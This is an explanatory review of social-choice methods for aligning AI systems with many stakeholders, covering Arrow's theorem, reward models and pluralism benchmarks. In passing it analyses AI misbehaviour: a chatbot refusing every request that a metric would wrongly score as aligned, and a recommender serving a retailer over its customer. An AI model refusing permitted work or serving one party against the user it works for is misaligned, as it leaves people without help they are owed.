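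### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Everyone states how far they will move from their own judgements and from their own weights. A person's utility is 0 if the agreement matches their own value system and falls with the square of each gap between the two. The formula divides each gap by 1 minus the weight the person gives to that value before squaring it, so a gap lowers utility more on values the person cares about more. A one-point gap on a safety judgement lowers the second friend's utility by (1 ÷ 0.4)², or 6.25, because that friend gives safety a weight of 0.6. The same gap lowers the third friend's utility by only 2.04, because their weight is 0.3.

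This restores part of the link that averaging the parts loses. If all four friends had to agree, the method would give the car 3.39 and car sharing 4.47, so car sharing would lead by slightly more than it does when the totals are averaged.

People whose value systems are close enough are linked into groups. In each round, everyone moves a little towards the people they are linked to and a little back towards their original position. Links break when two people are further apart than either of them accepts, and new links form when people come close enough. Eventually, each group settles on the value system with the highest total utility for its members. Nobody has to send their answers to a central computer, which helps protect privacy.

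The third and fourth friends have the closest judgements, 4.7 apart, and every other pair is at least 6.6 apart. With a distance limit of 5 and a generous limit on weights, those two would agree on car sharing and the others would keep their own value systems.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that people stay within their limits, because it compares their current positions with each other, not with their starting positions. Suppose seven people with equal weights each give an option a different whole-number rating from 1 to 7, and each accepts a distance of 1.5. Each rating is within 1.5 of the next, so all seven people can gradually move together and settle on 4. The first and last have then moved by 3, twice the distance they accepted.

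Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the Dutch consultation, this time with 876 participants, and on the European Values Study. They did not ask anyone for limits, but derived them from the distances between all pairs of value systems:

| Limit | Groups, Dutch consultation | Groups, European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
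| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not needed |

Of the 45 Dutch groups, one is large and the many others are small, often with a single member. The researchers prefer the division into eight groups, which achieves nearly the same range of utilities and is easier to interpret. Of the two European groups, one leans towards religiosity and consists mainly of eastern countries, plus Italy and Portugal, while the other leans towards permissiveness and is mainly western. The paper attributes the more favourable judgements of divorce and same-sex parents to the religious group, but this must be a mix-up, since in the country data religious citizens' average judgement of same-sex parents is −0.71 in Georgia and 0.44 in Sweden.

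They compare utilities with those under lp-regression:

| Method | Dutch consultation | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lp-regression, p = 1 | Widest range, with some very low utilities | Wider range than with two groups |
| Lp-regression, p = ∞ | For judgements, only from −12.33 to −8, with few people doing well | Wider range than with two groups |
| Several agreements | More people with high utilities; for weights, a much narrower range with 8 or 45 groups | Narrower range with 2 groups, narrowest with 11 |

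### How much of the gain comes from splitting people up

Some improvement is inevitable as the number of groups grows. If a group splits in two, each half can keep the old agreement or choose one that suits it better, so total utility can't fall. If each person forms their own group, everyone reaches the maximum utility of 0 without agreeing with anyone else.

The five privacy weights show how large this effect can be. With a single consensus at the mean, 0.30, the squared distances add up to 0.34. If the person with 0.8 leaves and the others settle on their own mean of 0.175, the sum falls by 92%, to 0.0275, even though the formula is the same and only the number of agreements has changed.

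The choice of comparison also favours the new method. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measure success by the utility that their method maximises, which neither p = 1 nor p = ∞ is designed to maximise. They do not compare it with p = 2, which also uses squared distances. The fairest evidence comes from comparing the results of their method when it uses one group and when it uses several. This comparison shows that a few agreements can represent these people much better than one, but it does not show that the new way of reaching agreements is better than the old.

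### Learning value systems from choices

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also divide a society into groups, but infer the value systems from what people choose. Their data are 3,492 choices between two train routes, made by 388 people in Switzerland who each chose nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The algorithm learns one shared grounding for three values (saving time, saving money and comfort) and a set of weights for each group. It repeatedly assigns people to the group whose weights best fit their choices and then adjusts the weights.

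With one value system for everyone, it reproduces 80.7% of a person's choices on average. Two groups raise this to 81.5% and three to 84.5%. The three groups look like this:

| Main concern | People | Main weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups make sense given the purposes of people's trips, which the algorithm had no data on. Business travellers make up 23% of the group that cares about time, compared with 9% overall, and shoppers make up 16% of the group that cares about cost, compared with 8% overall.

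But disagreement between people explains only a small part of the errors. A model of the same size that ignored the three values but still treated the whole society as one person reproduced 96.4% of the choices. It may have memorised some of them, but the result suggests that the errors come mainly from describing choices as a weighted sum of three values, not from using one value system for everyone.

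The meaning of comfort is also uncertain. Nobody asked the passengers which route was more comfortable. The researchers assumed that a route with fewer changes and shorter intervals is, and let the algorithm decide the 28% of cases in which one route had fewer changes but the other had shorter intervals. With a single group, the algorithm gave comfort a weight of 0.99, so "comfort" may include other factors that helped to predict the choices. The grounding's perfect coherence of 1 shows only that the algorithm reproduced the researchers' own definitions. When they enforced these definitions less strictly, a single value system reproduced 89.5% of the choices, but its definition of saving time matched theirs in only 64% of comparisons.

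*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions and tests it on comparisons the algorithm had not seen. In a simulated fire, with 15 artificial agents who weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs, the algorithm correctly predicts 96.8% of preferences. For a simulated car, with 28 agents who weigh reaching the destination, safety and comfort, it predicts 90.8%. An earlier algorithm that does not look for groups while learning predicts 92.2% in the fire test and 89.0% in the car test. The agents are designed to choose by a weighted sum of their values, so the test does not show whether people choose that way.

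The algorithm also learns a separate way of acting for each group, so a car could drive differently depending on who is inside. But safety here means respecting pedestrians, who have no say in which group's driving style they encounter.

### When one decision binds everyone

If the four friends want to travel together, it does not help them to know that two agree on car sharing and the others have their own value systems. The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân has the same problem, because one of its eight groups ranks becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands first and another ranks it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if the groups live apart, but a wind farm in one area would still affect people in other areas who can see it.

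Lera-Leri and colleagues propose, as future work, finding communities of like-minded people, computing a consensus for each, and then merging the results. Merging them still requires deciding how much each group should count. For the five privacy weights, the consensus is 0.175 for the group of four and 0.8 for the group of one. Weighting these values by group size gives 0.30, the same mean as without groups. Weighting them equally gives 0.49, but then one person counts as much as the other four together. The groups are still useful for showing who disagrees about what.

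Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss participatory budgets, in which residents vote on projects that affect everyone. In Paris in 2023, about 6.5% of residents voted, and wealthier people are more likely to take part. They recommend p = 1 when participation is high and representative, and p = ∞ for projects such as ramps, which matter greatly to a few people. To correct for low turnout among poorer residents, they suggest a p in between. But a higher p gives more influence to unusual views, whoever holds them. If the poorer residents have ordinary views and a few wealthy ones have extreme views, a higher p helps those wealthy residents. Raising the influence w of the under-represented group would correct for low turnout more directly.

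They also warn that a consensus on values may not lead to decisions that people accept. They propose choosing the value system whose decisions differ least from those each person's own value system would produce. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues regard their limits as a way to achieve this, but similar value systems can still lead to different choices. The hospital manager, for example, would switch from mixed to record triage if she gave privacy only slightly less weight.

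Comparing the friends' decisions directly is easy. Three prefer car sharing and one prefers the car, so car sharing differs from fewer people's decisions. With two options and equal influence, this is a majority vote, which ignores how strongly the first friend prefers the car. With three or more options, the group has to combine whole rankings, and the majority's preferences can form a cycle.

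## What Arrow's theorem and related results rule out

Suppose the payers like mixed triage least, because the hospital then has to pay for both the software and the nurses' time. The three groups rank the options like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Interview | Mixed | Record |
| Nurses | Mixed | Record | Interview |
| Payers | Record | Interview | Mixed |

If each group has one vote, interview triage beats mixed triage, mixed beats record, and record beats interview, each by two to one. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, two of the three groups would prefer another. If the hospital votes on two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides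 the result.

An alignment score cannot reproduce these majorities. If interview triage scores higher than mixed and mixed scores higher than record, interview must score higher than record, even though two of the three groups disagree. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting.

### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their current form:

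- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.

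With at least three options and two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking and adds them up. It always yields a ranking but fails the independence condition.

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Comparing strengths of preference between people would avoid his impossibility result, but only those who think such comparisons are possible can use this approach.

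The political scientist William Riker and his followers concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. By the same argument, if stakeholders' rankings do not combine into one ranking, an aggregate alignment score has nothing to measure and mainly reflects the formula somebody chose.

### Why the conditions lead to a dictator

The usual proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive on a pair of options if, whenever all its members prefer the first option to the second, the overall ranking places the first above the second. By the Pareto condition, everyone together is decisive on every pair. The proof then shows that a decisive group with more than one member always contains a smaller decisive group.

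A group that can decide the ranking of one pair of options when everyone else disagrees can decide the ranking of every pair. Suppose the patients get their way when they prefer interview to record triage and everyone else disagrees. Now imagine that they rank interview first, record second and mixed third, while everyone else puts record first. Interview ranks above record overall because the patients prevail on that pair, and record ranks above mixed because everyone agrees on it, so interview must rank above mixed. The others could have ranked interview and mixed either way, and by independence the overall ranking of these two depends only on how people rank them against each other. The patients are therefore decisive on this pair as well, and similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

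To see how a decisive group shrinks, suppose that the patients and nurses together are decisive and that everyone has the rankings in the table. Both groups prefer mixed to record, so mixed ranks above record in the collective ranking. If interview triage also ranks above record, the patients have prevailed on that pair against both the nurses and the payers. If it doesn't, it must rank below mixed, and the nurses have prevailed on that pair against both the patients and the payers. Either way, one group has prevailed on a pair alone and is therefore decisive on every other pair too. Repeating the argument shrinks any decisive group to a single person, who is the dictator.

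The proof depends on allowing any combination of rankings, including the one that produces the cycle. Independence then extends the result from that case to every other case in which each person ranks the two options in the same order as before.

### Values in place of voters

The rankings in Arrow's theorem need not come from different people. In 1986, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the theorem to industrial decisions with several criteria, and Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to a single person torn between several points of view. If a person's values supply only rankings, any rule for combining them will sometimes produce a cycle, go against all the values at once, or depend on irrelevant options, unless it follows one value wherever that value favours one option over another.

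Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such cycles in a comparison of language models. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. With one vote per criterion, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, which beats GPT-3.5, which beats GPT-4.

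Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that the theorem also threatens the choice between scientific theories, where the criteria include simplicity, scope and fit to the data. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, replied that the unrestricted domain, which requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings, makes no sense there, because new data can change how well a theory fits but not how simple it is. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so two criteria give more than 2.2 billion combinations. In Morreau's simple model of science, at most 511 of them can occur.

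The hospital's values are restricted in the same way. Interview triage opens no records, mixed triage opens some, and record triage opens all, so the privacy ranking is always the same. Each value could in principle rank the three options in 13 ways, counting ties, which gives 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197, combinations for three values. With the privacy ranking fixed, only 169 remain. Arrow's proof does not work under this restriction, but cycles are still possible. If the safety ranking matched the nurses' and the low-cost ranking matched the payers', the three values would form the same cycle as the three groups.

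Morreau also concedes that related theorems don't need an unrestricted domain, only a "rich" one, in which the criteria rank different sets of options in many different ways. Even the simple model contains such domains. These theorems would probably apply to a formula that a hospital used for every decision, from triage to parking, but might not apply to one it used only for triage.

### How often majorities cycle

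Cycles cannot occur if the number of voters is odd, the options lie on a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The triage rules lie on a line from most to least use of software, but the payers in the table do not have single-peaked preferences, because they like both ends better than the middle.

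Gordienko and colleagues tested how often ranking models by a majority of criteria gives a consistent order, using scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge for language models. Over many selections of models and criteria, the ranking was consistent in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. They also found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but only by searching through many sets of three criteria. Three measures of accuracy never produced a cycle, whereas one measure of accuracy combined with speed and length gave a consistent ranking in only 81% of cases. Cycles are therefore most likely when the criteria conflict, which is also when people most want help from a score.

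Cycles seem to be very rare among voters. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, reconstructed voters' rankings from surveys about 253 elections in 59 countries. Only one election, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, lacked a majority winner, and it had one when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented voters.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible chatbot answers grows, even with only three people judging them. But their proof assumes that people draw their rankings at random, though some answers can be more likely to rank high than others. A single cycle among thousands of answers also satisfies the result, even if all the answers in it are bad. A more worrying result is that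 the chance that some answer beats all the others falls towards zero. With three judges, that chance is roughly proportional to one divided by the square root of the number of answers.

Real judgements look more orderly than those in this model. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics and reports that cycles were no more common than chance (about 21%) on any of nine criteria, and significantly rarer on four. Many cycles remain, but the result suggests a weak shared taste rather than rival camps.

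### Protected choices

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict that does not depend on independence or on a complete ranking. His example has two people, a prude and a lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd read it. The lewd's first choice is for the prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

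If people may decide for themselves what they read, then nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the two protected choices and the Pareto condition together again produce a cycle.

The conflict arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. A hospital could avoid it by ignoring patients' preferences about whether other patients' records are opened. The hospital would then sometimes reject an outcome that everyone prefers, but many people would accept that in order to let patients decide about their own records.

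Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Sen's theorem that no democratically trained AI system can respect the private ethical preferences of all its users, but his example does not show this. Two people rank three statements a chatbot could make about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is complicated. One person ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. Mishra lets protected choices put "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist". This ranking is consistent and satisfies the Pareto condition, since both people prefer "complicated" to "fascist".

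What a chatbot tells the public about a party is also not really a private matter. A chatbot can let each user choose in private matters, such as the tone of their own conversations. This violates the Pareto condition only if users care enough about each other's conversations to want to trade away control of their own. Mishra is right that no single setting can suit everybody, but that follows from the fact that people disagree, without any impossibility theorem.

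### Reasons to misreport

People have little reason to give false answers when a score only describes opinions, but they have more reason to when it decides something. In the first comparison of the triage rules, record triage wins with a mean score of 6, ahead of mixed triage with 5.7 and interview triage with 5. The patients gave these options 3, 4 and 5. If they report 0, 4 and 10 instead, the means become 5, 5.7 and 6.7, and interview triage, their favourite, wins. If the payers then exaggerate too, reporting 10, 7 and 0 instead of 9, 7 and 5, mixed triage wins, which was neither group's first choice.

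Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks one winner and at least three options can win, then either it is a dictatorship or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version covers ratings as well as rankings, so asking people how strongly they feel does not solve this problem.

In the example of the five privacy weights, exaggeration moved the mean but not the median. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that misreporting never helps under the median, as long as each person only wants the result to be close to their own true rating. The theorem does not apply to such preferences because they are single-peaked.

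People also need some idea of what others will report before they can gain by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues note that not knowing what others will report can weaken the temptation to misreport, but that this effect is unreliable. It would be a poor defence for a hospital that publishes its formula and consults the same three groups every year.

### What the theorems imply for AI systems

Mishra also applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for doing this democratically. The theorem does not concern uniqueness, since it implies that no rule at all meets the five conditions. But different reasonable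 rules do give different results, as Mishra's own figures illustrate:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
| 45% | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 1 |
| 25% | Output 3 | Output 1 | Output 2 |

Output 2 has the most first places. If the least popular output drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their second choice, output 1 wins by 55% to 45%. Mishra apparently swaps these two results, reporting output 1 as the winner by first places and output 2 as the winner by majority. In head-to-head votes, the three outputs form a cycle. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule, which is good advice regardless of the theorem.

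Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside because AI systems may be able to compare people's preferences, and relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. Suppose a small population is very happy. Adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, while making the original people slightly happier, seems to make things no worse. Spreading welfare equally over the enlarged population, at a low but positive level, also seems acceptable if enough people gain. But these two steps produce a huge population with lives barely worth living, which most people consider worse than the original small one.

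Eckersley concludes that AI systems with high-stakes tasks should have objectives that leave some comparisons between outcomes open. At least two comparisons in the cycle must be open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it. A system could also assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the conditions that form a cycle, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 100%. With a cycle of four conditions, at least one of those probabilities is therefore 25% or more.

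This argument has little force for a hospital that scores triage rules for a fixed group of stakeholders, because the cycle depends on comparing populations of different sizes. Eckersley expects similar theorems about other conflicting goals, such as freedom and fairness, but does not prove any. When a comparison is left open, the system still needs a way to choose. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person or choosing at random, among other options, and admits that none is ideal.

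Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, treats sources of data, such as different hospitals, as voters. The only learning algorithm that satisfies conditions like Arrow's uses data from a single source. One condition requires the result to stay the same if someone rescales the errors of any one source. Pooling the data violates this condition, but there is no reason to insist on it if all the hospitals measure errors in the same unit. The theorem is still useful because it shows that knowing the strength of each preference is not enough to avoid a dictator; the strengths must also be comparable.

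*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes an experiment in which two AI agents negotiate over who gets treated in a hospital. The researchers connect the limits of such negotiation to Arrow's theorem, but the theorem is about combining fixed rankings, and negotiators can change theirs. The two agents together sometimes met standards of fairness that neither would have met alone.

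*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no single system can be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. This claim can be no stronger than the conditions that define "fair", and some of Arrow's conditions are easier to give up than others.

### Choosing which condition to give up

Every scoring procedure either gives up one of Arrow's conditions or uses more than rankings:

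| Procedure | What it gives up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Social ordering | Sometimes there is no winner |
| Outranking with a veto | Social ordering | Some options remain incomparable |
| Adding up points for ranks | Independence | A new option can reverse the order of two others |
| Most important value first | Non-dictatorship | Other values only break ties |
| Montes and Sierra's product rule | Weak Pareto | Improving both values can lower the score |
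| Adding up weighted scores | The restriction to rankings | The scores must share a common unit |

Only the failure of the Pareto condition is clearly a mistake. Letting one value act as a dictator may be tolerable, even though letting one person do so is not. Some hospitals, for example, would let safety decide whenever two options differ on it. But this kind of rule can also go wrong. In Morreau's example, scientists who always chose the theory that best fits the data would end up with complicated theories that reproduce every error in the data and predict badly.

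According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is to weaken independence. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because independence forbids using some evidence of how strongly people care. Someone who ranks two options first and last among ten probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them side by side. But there are many ways to weaken independence, and they can produce different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. The Borda count ranks them C, B, A. Repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first places gives A, B, C. Dropping the narrowest majority from the cycle of majority preferences gives B, C, A.

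*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that chatbot developers have already made this choice, often without knowing it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does, if it can give each answer any score. An answer's rank depends on how often people prefer it to another answer drawn at random.

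Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer adds a slightly worse paraphrase of B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers. But B now wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the paraphrase, so its average rises to 70% and it overtakes A. Giving up independence does harm here because a language model can produce any number of paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to define how similar near-duplicates must be.

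Reward models can even violate the Pareto condition, because they have to score answers by general features. For example, suppose a model can only reward or punish length, and everyone prefers a ten-line answer to a one-line answer, and a one-line answer to a two-line answer. The model fits these preferences best by rewarding length, so it ranks two lines above one, even though everyone prefers one. Real reward models use far richer features, but the survey reports that the problem can also occur in more complex models.

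Another approach is to give up on a single winner. A maximal lottery chooses at random, with probabilities such that no other option or lottery beats it on average in a majority vote. For Mishra's figures, it picks output 1 with 50% probability, output 2 with 40% and output 3 with 10%. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. A chatbot can vary its answers in this way, but a hospital could hardly keep changing its triage rule at random.

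Gordienko and colleagues suggest a more practical procedure. They first check whether the majority of criteria gives a consistent ranking, then whether one option beats all the others. If neither holds, they report the smallest group of options that each beat everything outside the group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests. It gave a full ranking for 40 datasets, a single winner for 21, a shortlist for 18 and no result for one.

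According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most social choice theorists now use Arrow's theorem to study trade-offs between procedures and no longer treat it as proof that all of them fail. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes measuring how far an AI system meets each condition, instead of only whether it does. A rule that breaks independence once in a thousand decisions would rate better than one that breaks it more often, although both fail the condition as Arrow's theorem defines it.

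## Reporting disagreement instead of averaging it

A hospital can publish the whole score profile instead of a single ranking. Arrow's theorem does not apply to the profile, because the theorem concerns rules that produce a ranking. The hospital also doesn't have to assume that a point for a payer equals a point for a patient, or that some gain in safety makes up for lost privacy.

Anyone with the profile can calculate a mean, a minimum or a product using their own weights, but nobody can recover its nine scores from a mean of 6. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that training AI systems on average preferences treats the differences between people as noise. They also point out that developers trade off helpfulness against harmlessness without saying so, for example when they choose training data. Separate scores would make that trade-off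 visible. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that learning what people believe is different from deciding how a system should act on it. For example, a survey can show how many patients object to record triage, but not how much their objection should count.

### How often two agents conflict

Kierans and colleagues measure disagreement directly, with a model adapted from research on public controversies. Its agents can be people, AI systems or both. In each problem area, such as grocery shopping, every agent holds at most one goal, and c is the probability that two given goals are incompatible. Misalignment is the probability that two different agents, drawn at random, hold incompatible goals, which equals the average of c over all pairs of agents.

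If all the goals exclude one another, the formula becomes

Misalignment = (sum of 2 × nᵢ × nⱼ over every pair of goals) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

where nᵢ is the number of agents with goal i and n is the total number of agents. Ten agents who split six to four score 2 × 6 × 4 ÷ 90, or 0.53.

The score is highest when the agents split evenly among the goals. With n agents and k goals, each agent then conflicts with n − n/k of the n − 1 others, and this fraction approaches (k − 1)/k as the population grows. Kierans and colleagues call (k − 1)/k an upper bound, but small populations exceed it. For example, two agents with opposite goals score 1. The maximum matters when interpreting a score, because in a large population it is about 0.5 with two goals, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten.

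To cover several areas, the model assigns each agent a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about each area. It multiplies each pair's conflict by the geometric mean of their two weights, √(w₁ × w₂), and averages the results over all pairs and then over all areas. A conflict therefore counts for little if either side hardly cares, which makes the model a poor fit for AI systems. If patients have a weight of 1 for privacy, and triage software has a weight of 0 and opens every record, their conflict score is 0, although indifference to what people care about is one of the main faults an alignment score should detect.

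In one case study, a retailer's recommender system suggests groceries and household items to a customer. For household items, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to move its stock, and the recommender maximises the value of the basket. The weights and conflicts that Kierans and colleagues assume give these results:

| Pair | Groceries | Household items |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.08 | 0.32 |
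| Customer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Misalignment (average) | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26. The 0.70, for example, is a conflict of 0.9 multiplied by √(0.6 × 1.0). The inputs are invented, so the case shows how the formula works but is not evidence about real recommenders.

The other case study simulates 1,000 agents, each a self-driving car or a pedestrian, in eight areas that include collisions, red lights and speed. The cars' weights come from the penalties in a driving simulator, and the researchers estimated the pedestrians' weights. Both groups want to avoid every accident and violation, but they may disagree about how to do so. Even if they disagree completely and there are as many cars as pedestrians, the overall score is only about 0.11. The score for collisions with pedestrians alone would be 0.35, but the other seven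 areas, to which pedestrians give weights between 0.01 and 0.15, lower the average.

### Whether the AI serves anyone

Suppose 999 people share one goal and a single AI system pursues an incompatible one. The misalignment score is 2 × 1 × 999 ÷ (1,000 × 999), or 0.002, where 0 is perfect alignment, even though the AI conflicts with every person. If the people were split about evenly between the two goals, the score would rise to about 0.5, although the AI would then be serving half of them. The measure treats the AI as one of 1,000 members of the population. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores power relations, which matter here because a widely used system can affect far more people than any one person does.

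The recommender example shows the same weakness. Misalignment would fall from 0.42 to 0.22 whether the recommender adopted the customer's goal and weight for household items or the retailer's. The score therefore does not distinguish a recommender that serves the customer from one that serves the retailer.

The natural repair is to count only the pairs that include the AI:

AI misalignment = (sum of c between the AI's goal and each person's goal) ÷ (number of people)

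The AI that opposes all 999 people now scores 1. The recommender's conflict over household items is 0.70 with the customer and 0.25 with the retailer, so it serves the retailer better. Kierans and colleagues mention changing how the model draws pairs but advise against it because they want to help align AI more fairly. Fairness is a good reason not to count some people more than others, but the repair still counts every person once.

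The repaired measure no longer shows how divided people are, even though their division limits what any AI can achieve. If people split evenly among k exclusive goals, an AI that pursues one goal conflicts with (k − 1)/k of the people, so the old ceiling becomes the best score such an AI can get. If they split 60 to 40, the AI scores 0.4 by pursuing the majority's goal and 0.6 by pursuing the minority's. The repair therefore averages over people again, which favours the majority. Reporting the AI's conflict with each group separately avoids this. The model also treats an agent without a goal as conflicting with nobody, so a chatbot that refused every request would count as perfectly aligned.

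### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways in which an AI system can reflect disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

Overton pluralism means presenting all reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Wu and Bodhwani measure Overton pluralism with two figures. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that a response includes, and validity is the share of the response's viewpoints that people actually hold. Validity is needed because a response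 could get perfect coverage by listing every imaginable view. If people hold three views and a chatbot presents the two most popular plus a ban on all cars, which nobody wants, its coverage and validity are both 2/3.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does. One way to measure the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the chatbot's and the population's shares for each answer. A chatbot that gives the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time is at a distance of 0.2 from the city's population. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but a chatbot that matched the population would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

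Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective on request. It is scored by how much closer the request brings the chatbot's answers to those of the people who hold that perspective. Suppose people with limited mobility split 10%, 60% and 30%, and the chatbot by default answers like the whole city, at a distance of 0.4 from the group's answers. Asked to take the group's perspective, it recommends exemptions 90% of the time and no change 10% of the time. Its answers have shifted by 0.6, but the distance has fallen only to 0.3 because it exaggerates the group's support for exemptions.

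### What recent evaluations measure

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published OvertonBench in 2026 after a study with 1,208 participants. It reports a single OvertonScore, the proportion of viewpoints that a model's response includes. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), PluralEval, also from 2026, collects opinions from crowd discussions and uses a language model to judge which of them a response expresses. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that the OvertonScore rises with every perspective a response adds, even if the addition makes one group like the response less or makes it too long to read. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between the OvertonScore and political neutrality, so covering many views does not make a chatbot neutral.

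Overton pluralism is also the least studied kind. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, 29 of which specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose views counted. Some works covered several combinations of the two. Of the 38 combinations, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. None of the four checked coverage separately by country or social group, so a response could pass while leaving out views common in one community.

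Tests of distributional pluralism can easily produce a profile of scores by country, because surveys record where people live. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 2,088 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, covering 28,763 country-question pairs. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by country, in which models matched people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland most closely and people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh least closely. A single worldwide average would hide this pattern. Similarly, a model can match a whole population perfectly while making opposite errors about two groups within it.

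Alignment training seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is also 0 for identical distributions. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it, and it rose for nearly all the other models they tested. Those models are old, but *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets, also found a trade-off between standard alignment and simulating diverse opinions. The models simulated specific demographic groups less accurately.

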